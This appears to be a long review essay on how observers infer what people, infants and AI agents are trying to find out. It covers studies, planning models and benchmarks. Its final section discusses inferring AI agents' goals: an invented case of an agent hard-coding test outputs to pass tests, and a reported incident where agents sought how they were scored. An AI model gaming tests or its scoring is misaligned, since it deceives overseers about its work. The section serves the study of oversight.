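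### What someone is trying to find out

Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed people playing a guessing game with a closed box. In one round, the player shook the box to work out how many objects it held, and in the other, to work out their shape. Other people then watched two silent clips of the same player, without seeing the player's face, and said which clip came from which round. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

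| Experiment | Contents of the box | Players | Viewers | Viewers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or 15 coins; a sphere or a cube | 16 | 100 | 76.2% |
| 2 | 9, 12 or 16 coins; a sphere, a cylinder or a cube | 18 | 100 | 65.9% |
| 3 | Always 20 small cubes | 18 | 100 | 63.7% |
| 4 | As in Experiment 3, with minimal instructions for viewers | As in Experiment 3 | 100 | 63.7% |

In the first two experiments, viewers might have been reacting to the contents of the box, since a box of coins moves differently from a box with one large solid in it. In the third, every box held the same cubes, but the players thought the number or shape could vary. Viewers still did clearly better than chance. They were less accurate than in the first experiment, but most of the drop had already appeared in the second, where the contents still differed and the players' task was harder. The contents therefore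 probably helped viewers only a little.

In the second experiment, only 4 of the 18 players guessed correctly in both rounds, but viewers did well even with players who got both wrong. In a fifth experiment, viewers described the clips from the third experiment in their own words. When asked why people were shaking the boxes, 75% said that the players were trying to find something out. When then asked what the players wanted to know, 74% mentioned number or shape, and they matched these to the right clips more often than to the wrong ones.

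*Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds* (Droop and Bramley, 2022) used a task that made it possible to calculate how much a player's actions had revealed. Players spent 45 seconds dragging balls around a simulated world on a touchscreen. Some were trying to find out which of two labelled balls was heavier, and others whether the two balls attracted or repelled each other. Then 110 adults watched 16 recordings and decided whether each player was testing for mass or force. Some viewers could also see where the player's finger was.

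To measure how informative a recording was, Droop and Bramley used a computer model of an ideal observer, one with perfect memory and unlimited computing power. The model simulates how the balls would have moved under many combinations of masses and forces, and compares each simulation with what happened. A combination becomes more probable the better it matches, with some allowance for blurred vision. Summing over the combinations gives the probability p that the first ball is the heavier one, and the remaining uncertainty is

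H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

The observer's uncertainty is 1 bit if the two balls are equally likely to be the heavier one, 0.47 bits if the observer is 90% sure, and 0 if the observer is certain. The same formula applies to attraction and repulsion. Because the amount of blur is arbitrary, the measure can rank recordings but its absolute values have no meaning. For each goal and type of world, Droop and Bramley picked the recordings that revealed the most and the least about what the player wanted to know.

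Viewers were right 60% of the time overall, 66% on the informative recordings and 54% on the uninformative ones. They recognised 67% of the tests for force but only 53% of the tests for mass. On the tests for mass, viewers did better than chance only when the recording was informative and also showed the player's finger.

Much of this failure comes from viewers answering "force" too often. They gave that answer for 67% of the players who were testing for force and 47% of those who were testing for mass, so they could tell the two groups apart to some extent. Their lowest score, 33%, was for players testing for mass when the two balls attracted each other and the first was heavier. Only two recordings showed this case, so the figure is not very reliable, but balls that cling together may make any player seem interested in the force between them.

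### Whether someone is trying to find out anything

All these players were trying to learn something, and in most of the experiments viewers knew this from the instructions. In *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) tested whether viewers could recognise it for themselves. They made 216 videos in which some people tried to find out the number, shape or size of the objects in a box, while others tried to shuffle the objects, make them collide or make them jump into the air. A hundred viewers judged who was trying to learn something and who was trying to do something. The viewers could tell the difference even when they knew only that some videos showed "learning" and others "doing".

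A longer paper on the same question, *Learning looks different from doing*, adds two experiments. In one, viewers had to name the specific goal in each video. When they were wrong, they tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, or one kind of doing with another. With six goals to choose from, random mistakes would follow this pattern only 40% of the time. In the other experiment, viewers also distinguished learning from doing in their own words.

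The paper interprets the pattern of mistakes as a sign that viewers represent a goal at two levels, a general one such as "trying to learn" and a specific one such as "trying to learn the number". A viewer can then misjudge what someone is trying to learn but still recognise that they are trying to learn. But similar movements could produce the same mistakes. If everyone who feels for the contents of a box moves gently and pauses often, even a viewer with no concept of learning would confuse someone trying to learn the number with someone trying to learn something else. The case for two levels would be stronger if viewers confused different kinds of learning more often than the similarity of the movements predicts.

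In *Intuiting Informavores*, Varga (2024) tested infants by keeping an agent's final movement the same and changing what the agent knew. The 14-month-olds first watched a cartoon agent repeatedly choose a toy duck over a blue object. The two objects then dropped into separate boxes. Instead of going to either box, the agent climbed down to a platform from which it could see into both. In one version, the agent had seen both objects in full before they dropped, so it already knew where the duck was. In the other, it had seen only their tops, which were identical. The infants always knew where the duck was.

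Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Varga ran five experiments that relied on this tendency, with 24 infants in each. Varga and Kovács (2025) published the first four in a journal article, *Human infants appreciate that information bears value for other individuals*.

| Experiment | When the agent's choice makes sense | When it does not | Looking time when it makes sense (seconds) | Looking time when it does not (seconds) |
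|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent doesn't know which box holds the duck | Agent knows | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| 2 | Agent can't tell whether either object is the duck | Agent knows that neither is | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| 3 | Agent has seen only the tops of two new objects | Agent has seen them in full | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 4 | Agent picks a platform with a view of two boxes | Agent picks one with a view of a single box | 11.7 | 16.1 |
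| 5 | Agent can't work out which box holds the duck | Agent can work it out by elimination | 12.6 | 13.9 |

In the first experiment, infants might have looked longer at the knowledgeable agent only because they expected it to go straight to the duck. In the second experiment, the agent had no duck to go to, but infants still looked longer when it had nothing to learn from the platform.

In the third experiment, the agent had shown no preference for either object, so infants seem to accept that an agent may look at something new out of curiosity. This makes the earlier results harder to interpret, because an infant who expects agents to inspect anything they have only partly seen would respond as the infants did in all three experiments, whether or not the agent wanted a duck. Varga considers curiosity an unlikely explanation for the first two, because the agent already knew both kinds of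 object. A direct test would let the agent see all of the duck but only the top of the other object. An agent that wants the duck would then have no reason to visit the platform, while a curious one would.

### How much the answer is worth

Whether a person searches is also evidence of what they know and want, as it was for the doctor ordering tests. Suppose that lifting a box to see what is underneath takes 1 unit of effort for a strong person and 5 for a weak one. If neither lifts it, looking is worth less than 1 unit to the strong person but could be worth almost 5 to the weak one, so the strong person is more likely to know the answer already. If both lift it, looking is worth more than 5 units to the weak person but perhaps only slightly more than 1 to the strong one.

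*In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) tested whether four- and five-year-olds draw these conclusions. The 144 children met a strong puppet that lifted an empty box easily and a weak puppet that struggled with it. An experimenter then showed the children a toy duck under a second box. In the main experiments, she offered each puppet a chance to lift that box and find out what was there. In the controls, she went straight to the question.

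| What the puppets did with the second box | Question | Children | Predicted answer | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both declined to lift it | Who already knew what was there? | 48 | The strong puppet | 75% |
| They had no chance to lift it | Who already knew what was there? | 24 | No prediction | 67% chose the strong puppet |
| Both lifted it | Who really wanted to know? | 48 | The weak puppet | 67% |
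| They had no chance to lift it | Who really wants to know? | 24 | No prediction | 42% chose the weak puppet |

The children's answers are fairly good evidence that they connect effort with a desire to know, but weak evidence that they connect a refusal with knowledge, because they may simply have thought that strong puppets know more. Even when neither puppet had refused to look, two-thirds of the children thought the strong one knew what was under the box, which is not reliably different from the 75% who thought so after both had refused. Among four-year-olds, 10 of 12 chose the strong puppet when neither had refused, compared with 19 of 24 when both had.

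Aboody and colleagues argue that the four results together favour reasoning about costs. They compared this account with a rule that strong puppets know things and weak ones want to know them. Assuming that children follow whichever account is correct 75% of the time, the results are 111 times more probable under reasoning about costs than under the rule. This ratio comes entirely from the controls, because the two accounts make the same predictions for the main experiments. The children's answers about who wants to know favour reasoning about costs by 284 to 1, while their answers about who already knew favour the rule by about 2.6 to 1. When Aboody and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about how consistently children follow each account, the overall ratio fell to 19.5.

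Even the result about desire may not require weighing effort against benefits. The weak puppet visibly struggled with the second box, and children may have assumed that whoever tries harder wants something more. In the control, they had seen the weak puppet struggle only with the empty box.

The fourth infant experiment varies the amount of information instead of the effort. While a screen blocked the agent's view, the duck disappeared, so as far as the agent knew, it could be in any of three boxes. One platform had a view of two boxes and the other, equally far away, had a view of only one. If the boxes are equally likely, looking into two of them always reveals where the duck is, since it must be in the third if it is in neither. This provides 1.58 bits of information, compared with 0.92 for looking into one box.

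The agent is also more likely to see the duck directly from the better platform, with a chance of two in three instead of one in three. Infants could therefore respond the same way if they only expected the agent to go where it could see more boxes. The fifth experiment gives some support to this simpler explanation. The agent could see that two boxes were empty, so it could have worked out that the duck was in the third. When it went to check anyway, infants did not look significantly longer than when it had good reason to check. The full 1.58 bits in the fourth experiment depend on the same kind of elimination. But a null result from 24 infants is weak evidence, and Varga suggests that infants may have been unsure whether the agent had made the inference.

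The fourth experiment also has problems. Only the 12 infants who saw the worse choice first looked longer at it. A wall beside the worse platform also blocked the way to the middle box, where infants had last seen the duck go before it left the scene, so they may have expected the agent to take the clearer route to that box. Varga proposes repeating the experiment with the duck leaving through the box beside the worse platform. Infants who care about information should still be surprised when the agent chooses that platform, but those who expect it to follow the duck should not.

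### Movement cues or computed values

Adults might use familiar movements to recognise what someone wants to learn, without working out what those movements could reveal. Croom and colleagues noticed that players often shook the box up and down to judge how many objects were inside and tilted it from side to side to judge an object's shape. Someone who has handled enough boxes could learn that association.

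Droop and Bramley's viewers provide the best evidence for such cues. Many explained their answers by naming a technique. They thought a player was testing for force if the player moved one ball gently towards another or waited to see whether the balls drifted together, and testing for mass if the player crashed them together. Viewers who mentioned a technique were more often right. Viewers answered "force" 57% of the time, although the ideal observer learned more about mass from these recordings on average. How much the ideal observer learned did help predict viewers' answers, since they were more likely to say "mass" when a recording revealed little about force, but it did not account for all the differences in their answers. In the food-truck study, too, a heuristic based on movement predicted people's belief ratings almost as well as a POMDP did.

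But the ideal observer is a poor model of a viewer who computes what an action could reveal. It can infer mass from the exact angles at which balls bounce apart, which people cannot see precisely. It also measures what a player's actions did reveal, but the value of those actions as a way to find something out depends on what the player expected them to reveal. Viewers in the box experiments recognised the goals of players who had learned nothing useful, so they may well have been judging the attempt to learn. People could therefore be computing the value of information using a less precise model of physics than the ideal observer uses.

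The infant experiments provide the best evidence against an explanation based on movement alone. In the first three, the agent made the same trip to the platform in both versions, so infants could only have responded to what the agent had seen beforehand. This doesn't show that they calculated the value of information, because simply expecting an agent to look at what it has not seen would explain the result. Varga notes that an exact calculation would have to average over everything the agent might observe after each possible action, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

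An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing what a movement reveals while showing viewers the same video. One group would see the inside of an ordinary box. The other would see a box with a ridge across the middle, so that when it is tilted the objects drop over one at a time and click as they land. Both groups would be told that the player knew how the box worked, and would then watch the same clip of someone tilting it. Viewers who rely on familiar movements should say "shape" whichever box they saw, while those who work out what the player could learn should say "shape" for the ordinary box and "number" for the one with the ridge. The experimenters would first have to check that viewers understood the ridge, for instance by asking how they would count the objects themselves, because viewers who did not understand it would give the same answer as those who rely on movement.

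None of these studies includes that comparison, and even that would show only that viewers consider what an action can reveal. It would not show that they consider what the information is worth to the player. To test this, experimenters could tell viewers that the player will win a prize for correctly guessing the number of objects, or that the prize is the same whatever the player says. Shaking the box would be equally informative in both cases but would help the player win only in the first. Viewers who compute the value of information should expect a player who cares only about the prize to stop shaking sooner in the second case, or not to shake the box at all.

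## Household and language models of other minds: what is dropped to make them scale

Someone searching a real kitchen may have a dozen cupboards to choose from, and an observer has to work out what that person would do under every combination of goal and belief. Researchers applying inverse planning to such settings have mostly kept Bayes' rule and the idea of a belief, but simplified the planner. The planner calculates how valuable it is to look somewhere for information, so simplifying it can change what the observer concludes.

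### Keys in boxes and sentences about belief

Some researchers study how people judge sentences such as "the player thinks there might be a red key in box 2". The player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, each door needs a key of the same colour, and the keys may be inside closed boxes.

The first version of the model, in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the player knows where every key is and so never has to look for anything. Only the people watching are uncertain. The model's estimates correlated with the judgements of 100 participants at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs.

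The full version, in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), lets the player be ignorant or wrong. A language model first translates each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "Might" means the player gives something a probability of at least 0.2, "believes" means at least 0.75, and "must" at least 0.95. The observer then lists every combination of goal, key locations and initial belief (120 to 5,940 per puzzle) and reweights them after each move. A sentence scores highly if the moves are more probable when it is true than when it is false.

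In one puzzle, the player first walks away from box 3. People and the model both treat this as evidence that the player thinks box 3 is empty. When the player then finds box 2 empty and heads back towards box 3, both lower their ratings of that claim. They lower their ratings less for the claim that the player *initially* thought box 3 was empty, since the player may only have thought box 2 was more promising.

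Across 20 puzzles, the model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, or 0.81 with the sentences translated by hand. The correlation was 0.10 for a version in which the player already knows where the keys are, and 0.40 for one in which the player just moves closer to the gem. The best correlation for the language model GPT-4o was 0.52. The model did worst on claims about what the player knew at the start, at 0.31. It counts any true belief as knowledge, whereas people seemed reluctant to say that a player knew what was in a box before the player had looked inside.

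### A planner that expects to know everything next

To predict the player's moves, Ying and colleagues use the QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. For each place where the key might be, the planner works out how much an action would cost a player who knew the key was there. It then averages these costs, weighting each by the player's belief:

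Q(b, a) = Σ over s of b(s) × Q*(s, a)

Here Q*(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the shortest route to the goal, so lower values are better. Because a shortest route depends only on the state, the planner can compute it once and reuse it for every belief. This lets the observer handle thousands of combinations, though the largest puzzles still took about 20 seconds per move.

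The formula has no observation function. Uncertainty affects the choice of the next action, but the planner assumes the player will know the state after that action.

In an invented example, a player stands in the middle of a corridor with one box four steps to the left and another four steps to the right. One box holds the key, and the player is 60% sure it is the left one. The player can see into both boxes from a ledge one step above the start. Each step costs 1, and the game ends when the player has the key.

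| First step | Cost if the key is on the left | Cost if it is on the right | QMDP average | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Right | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Up to the ledge | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The second and third columns are for a player who knows where the key is after the first step, and the last column is for one who has to find out. Going left without looking takes 4 steps if the key is there and 12 if it is not, for an average of 7.2. Climbing to the ledge and back adds two steps but guarantees a direct walk to the key. A player who has stepped right by mistake does best to turn back and look.

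The best first step is therefore up, but QMDP selects left. It would not select the step up to the ledge whatever the player believed, because at least one of the other two steps always has an average of 5 or less. Bricking up the view would raise the true cost of the upward step to 9.2 without changing any QMDP value. The QMDP averages for left and right are also too low. This is typical, since *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that QMDP never underestimates what an agent can achieve.

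Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, conclude that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information, though it can work surprisingly well. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) goes further and calls information-gathering actions "always suboptimal" under QMDP. That is a little too strong, because in the Tiger problem with an exit, QMDP listens until one side has a lead of three, which happens to be the best rule. It values the first listen at −1 + 10 = 9, because it assumes the tiger's location will be known afterwards, while walking away is worth 0.

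QMDP would value listening at 9 even if the agent were deaf, so a deaf agent would listen forever. If waiting silently carried a smaller penalty than listening, the agent would wait instead. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a similar case, in which an agent has to guess between two states and QMDP favours delaying the guess because it wrongly assumes the state will become known. A QMDP planner may accept a penalty to delay, but it never assigns an action extra value for the information it reveals.

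### What the observer concludes instead

Ying and colleagues write that their player needs to gather information relevant to the goal, for example by finding out whether a key is in a certain box. They present QMDP as an efficient estimate of the player's costs and don't discuss the fact that it assigns no value to gathering information. This flaw does limited harm in their puzzles because opening a box both reveals what is in it and lets the player get the key. A player following QMDP goes to a box to fetch a key that may be there, and finds out in the process whether it is.

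A trip made only to look is harder to explain. Suppose an observer sees the player in the corridor step up to the ledge, and models the player's choices as softmax with β = 2.83, the value Ying and colleagues fitted. If the player wants the key, this step has a probability of about 2.5% under a QMDP planner and 96% under a planner that includes the value of information.

The observer may then decide that the player wanted to be up there. Suppose a gem lies one step beyond the ledge, and the observer initially thinks the player is equally likely to want the gem or the key. After the player takes one step up, an observer using QMDP is 98% sure that the player wants the gem, while one using the better planner still puts the odds at about even.

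Once the player turns back, the first observer again favors the key, giving it a probability of about 88%, but has to treat the step up as a mistake. It would therefore expect that mistake no less often when a wall blocks the view than when the view is clear.

The third explanation is a mistaken belief, and it can arise even when the only way to look in a box is to go and open it. Suppose one box is one step to the left and the other is six steps to the right. If the player believes the key is in the near box with probability p, checking that box first takes 8 − 7p steps on average, and checking the far one first takes 6 + 7p. Checking the near box first is therefore quicker on average whenever p is above 1/7, because it is so close. A QMDP player goes there first only if p is above 1/2.

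An observer using QMDP who sees the player open the near box will therefore conclude that the player probably expected to find the key there. But the player may have thought that unlikely and just wanted to rule the box out. People watching might well make the same mistake. Ying and colleagues' comparisons can't show whether they do, because the alternative models removed the player's uncertainty or planning, and none used a planner that values looking.

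### When watching someone else is worth the price

A later model by some of the same researchers, presented in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), does include the value of looking, but for a different agent. In its treasure hunt, a player needs an amulet to pass a coloured barrier, and only one of several wizards has it. A second character already knows which one. On each turn the player can move or, for a smaller penalty, stand still and watch the other character take a step.

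To interpret that character, the model scores each action by the cost of the best plan from the state the character believes to be true. This captures the value of looking even less than QMDP does, because it uses a single state instead of averaging over several possible ones. The omission does no harm here because the character is an expert with nothing to find out.

The player's own decision to watch gets a separate calculation. For each goal and belief the other character might have, the model imagines watching for T steps, updates the player's beliefs, and plans from there:

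value of watching = expected value of [ max over T of ( −T × cost of watching − cost of the plan afterwards ) ]

The player watches if the value of watching exceeds the value of acting at once, which is minus the cost of the plan the player would follow now. The formula can overstate the value of watching because it picks the best watching time T separately for each goal and belief the other character might have, as though the player would know when to stop. The value it gives still depends on what the player would learn and do next.

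Ying and colleagues compared the model with 206 people and found a correlation of 0.83 across the game's levels between the number of steps each spent watching. They also tested a version that watches whenever it expects to learn anything about the map, much like an agent with an information bonus. In one level, the player needed something from a red wizard, but the other character's route could reveal only which blue wizard had an amulet. Most people and the full model didn't watch, but the version that valued any information did. On average, people lost 77.4 points per game, compared with 76.7 for the full model and 78.9 for the other version.

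This is good evidence that people watch for information they can use. The study predicts how long people will watch when their goal is known, but it does not infer a player's goal from when they stop watching. The part of the model that does infer goals still assumes an agent that never needs to look.

### A cupcake somewhere in the apartment

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved the problem into simulated apartments with *MMToM-QA*, a benchmark with 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects, text describing the rooms and the person's actions, and 600 two-choice questions about what the person wants or believes. For example, if Emily walks past a wine glass towards a closed microwave with a cupcake in it, she is more likely to want a cupcake than a wine glass.

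Jin and colleagues' method, BIP-ALM, keeps the structure of inverse planning. It models the person as an agent in a POMDP and compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed actions. Jin and colleagues identify the policy, which supplies those probabilities, as the computational bottleneck, so they replace the planner with a small language model. They first train this model on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the people's true goals and beliefs. Given the state of the apartment, a goal and a list of places where the person thinks the object might be, the model then assigns a probability to the action the person took.

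One group of questions tests whether a system confuses searching a container with wanting something in it. In these questions, a person opens a container, closes it and takes nothing, so they probably want something that was not inside. Given both video and text, people answered 83% of the questions correctly, BIP-ALM 72%, and GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, 4%. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V scored so low because it treated the things in the container as the only possible goals.

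Later systems rely more on language models. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model selects the relevant mental states, proposes possible values for them and estimates every probability, including that of an action given a goal and a belief. The resulting diagram can have the form of a POMDP, but AutoToM does not solve the planning problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. AutoToM starts from the person's latest action and adds earlier ones only if the answer remains too uncertain, so it may leave out a look from early in the person's search.

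Gelpí and colleagues also combined a language model with inverse planning and tested the combination on the benchmark's goal questions. It did better overall than the other text-based methods they tested, especially on the questions about a container that someone opens and closes.

PDDL-Mind is the most accurate automated system in the table below. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it to find out what theory of mind benchmarks measure, and they describe it in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. A language model turns the story into a list of simple actions such as "move", "open" and "grab". An ordinary program checks that each action is possible and records where everything is and what the person has seen. The language model then answers the question from that record.

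| System | Year | What the language model does | Accuracy on MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2024 | Answers directly | 44.0% |
| BIP-ALM | 2024 | Supplies the probabilities of actions | 76.7% |
| AutoToM | 2025 | Supplies every probability | 83.0% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 2026 | Answers from a checked record | 88.3% |
| PDDL-Mind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | Answers from a checked record | 90.9% |
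| People, text only | 2024 | – | 82.5% |
| People, video and text | 2024 | – | 93.0% |

The comparison is rough because some systems used information from the videos and others used only text. The AutoToM figure is the one Yi and colleagues list, but an early version of the paper reported 75.5%. Neither of the language models in the 2026 tests is still current, so the table is weak evidence of how today's models would do without help.

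PDDL-Mind has no planner and no model of how probable an action is, yet it outscores the systems that do inverse planning. Using the checked record raised GPT-4o's accuracy on goal questions from 43.5% to 85.7%. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test whether a system can keep track of events. They also examined 40 of the remaining errors on this benchmark and a similar one, and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one of these 27, GPT-4o concludes that Karen was looking for chips, even though she opened a microwave, saw a bag of chips and left it there.

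Even a perfect score would not show that a system understands why people look where they do. When someone is about to open the fridge, the expected answer is that they think the object is inside, which is sensible when the alternative is that they think it is not. The questions don't test whether the system recognizes that someone might check a nearby cupboard even if they think it is probably empty.

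### What a learned likelihood leaves out

A language model can estimate the probability of an action in one step, without solving a planning problem, even if nobody listed that action in advance. It may also be better than QMDP at predicting when people will look for information. If people in its training data often check a shopping list before opening cupboards, it can give checking the list a high probability, whereas QMDP would treat it as a waste of time.

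BIP-ALM's language model has no separate quantity for what the person stands to learn. It receives a list of places where the person thinks the object might be, so it can learn that people don't reopen a cupboard they have just found empty. But the list doesn't include the probability of each place, and the calculation doesn't compare what the person would do after different discoveries. If the simulated people always checked the fridge first, the model could predict the same of someone whose fridge was far away and unlikely to contain the object. Jin and colleagues report more generally that the model's probabilities are sometimes wrong because language models sometimes fail at planning.

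Jin and colleagues tested their method on real people controlling a character in two unfamiliar apartments and found that it still worked, which shows that it does not depend on the particular rooms or on simulated behaviour. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) includes word lists that turn the apartment into an ancient Egyptian palace and the microwave into a heating pot. Such changes can reveal whether a system relies on familiar words, but they do not change the value of each look.

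A more direct test would use an action whose only effect is to provide information. Suppose a list on the kitchen wall says what is in each cupboard, and reading it requires a short detour. In the first version, the person has not seen the list; in the second, they have just read it; in the third, they know it is years out of date. A planner that values information should predict the detour only in the first version. QMDP would give the detour the same low probability in the first and third, and could not explain why anyone took it. A language model might get all three right because its training data probably includes many descriptions of people consulting lists, so the test would also need less familiar ways of finding things out. None of the benchmark's seven question types includes an action of this kind.

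## AI agents that investigate before they act

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, such as searching the web, opening files or running programs, and reading the results. It does these things in nearly every task, so they give an observer only weak evidence of its ultimate goal, just as seeing a person search a kitchen is weak evidence of what they are looking for.

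In an invented example, an agent has to repair a faulty program, and an observer wonders whether the agent wants the program to work or only to pass its tests. Suppose the agent opens a test file with probability 0.90 if it wants a working program and 0.95 if it only wants to pass the tests. Opening one then multiplies the odds that it only wants to pass by about 1.06, and ten such actions, if they were independent, would multiply them by about 1.7. Writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results is much stronger evidence. If the agent would do this with probability 0.01 if it wants a working program and 0.30 if it only wants to pass, doing so multiplies the odds by 30.

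### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

An observer usually wants to know an agent's goals to predict its behaviour in situations where nobody has watched it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can predict. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, which specifies what would happen if someone changed any part of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where the observer watched the agent, and that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. The observer can measure the utility, which runs from 0 to 1, so only the agent's model is hidden.

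The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. Half of these recover with A, and all of them recover with B. A hospital then gives every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The observer has no data on how the other 60% would respond, so the AI might expect all of them to recover with a given treatment, or none. It could therefore expect A to work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for anywhere from 40% to 100%.

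If the treatment does not affect blood pressure, the lower limit on how much better the AI thinks B is than A is

P(this level and recovery | B) − P(this level and recovery | A) − P(any other level)

which here is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The observer can rule out A only if the result is positive, so the AI might choose either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had this blood pressure to begin with, and that the two recovery terms were 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. The limit would be 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

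Watching the agent in more settings narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, no matter how much past behaviour it has seen. The limits also loosen if the agent pursues something that only tended to accompany the measured utility. If recovery meant only a 90% chance of success by the AI's own standard, the lower limit for B over A would fall from −0.4 to −0.64. If there were no known connection between recovery and that standard, the limit would fall to −1 and be uninformative.

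The theorems cover a single decision, with no opportunity to investigate first. If the medical AI could order a test before choosing, the observer would also have to predict whether the AI would think the test worthwhile. But investigation could make the final choice easier to predict. If the AI found out how the second drug worked, and the observer already knew, the observer would no longer be unsure of the AI's choice because of doubts about its model of the world.

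### Reading goals and beliefs from grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes drawn in text. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that it values keys.

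They also tried to find out what the agent believed by training a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. They then checked each move against the reconstructed maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some mistakes may therefore be sensible actions based on false beliefs, as when the student walked around the building to look for an absent truck. But the figure probably overstates how many are, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a fairly open maze, so even an inaccurate reconstruction would make many mistakes look correct by chance.

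The agent could see the whole maze, so it never needed to explore. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly to keep exploration from complicating the results, and partly because models had navigated poorly in an earlier version with hidden squares. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to dead ends. An observer who assumed the models were planning competently would have looked for a purpose in those detours.

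*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a team that includes some of the same researchers. The team used probes to infer the beliefs of the same language model, and a simple form of IRL to infer its values, from 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. The IRL model assumes softmax choice and scores each move by the value of the square it leads to. Using values inferred from the language model's internal activity after it had reasoned about the move, the IRL model predicted 45.2% of moves from positions it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using values inferred from activity before the reasoning, it predicted only 29.2%.

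Okcu and colleagues calculated the value of Howard's clairvoyant to the agent, which is how much better the agent could do if it knew its exact state. The average rose from 0.214 before reasoning to 0.314 after. The agent could already see the whole maze and had no action for looking, so this increase does not mean that reasoning made it more inclined to investigate. The probe also located the agent less accurately after reasoning, which by itself could make perfect information seem more valuable. Because the researchers fitted the values separately for the two stages, the averages may not be on the same scale.

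Other researchers use the value of information to help agents decide when to investigate. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues have an agent weigh the expected benefit of asking its user a question against the user's effort in answering. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to stop gathering information once they have enough, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses estimates of uncertainty and cost to guide exploration. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to reverse such a calculation to infer a language-model agent's goal, using a planner that assigns value to information.

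### Searches that miss most of what is there

An observer would also need to know how well the agent can search. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a POMDP in which the hidden state is a document divided into passages. The agent sees a summary and sends queries. Each query returns every passage close enough to it in meaning, by a numerical measure, and the reward is the share of passages found by the end. The agent's belief state is a text listing what it has found, because a probability distribution over everything it might have missed would be too large to manage.

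Kim and colleagues tested six models on 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The best results were 42.5% of passages for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys, rising to 57.6% and 38.2% when the researchers showed the agents where the gaps were. Part of the shortfall comes from the matching rule, which can reject a sensible query. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest by late 2026.

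The agents also judged their progress poorly. When Kim and colleagues asked them what share of the passages they had found, four of the six models gave estimates that were less accurate than guessing the average share every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported that it had nearly finished when it had found very little. So an agent that never opens an important file may have failed to find it or wrongly thought its search was complete, and an observer should not assume that the agent was avoiding the file.

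SeekerGym rewards agents for finding passages, and they make no later decision that depends on what they find, so it does not test whether agents search with a further purpose. Agents also cannot decide when to stop, and when an agent stops is often the best clue to why it was searching.

### Replaying a search with the information supplied

The purpose of a search can matter a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident had mainly wanted to learn how their work was scored, not to take the answers. Its investigators could read the agents' reasoning but could not query the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved if it had known more.

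Anyone with access to the model and a sealed copy of the setting could run such a test. Unlike a person, who would remember the first time through, an AI agent can start from the same point hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs, while the investigator changes only the information the agent starts with. The table shows the behavior that would be expected from each of three simple motives.

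| What the agent receives at the start | It wants to know how scoring works | It wants the answers | It searches whatever it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Searches | Searches | Searches |
| A full account of the scoring | Stops | Searches | Searches |
| The answers | Searches | Stops | Searches |

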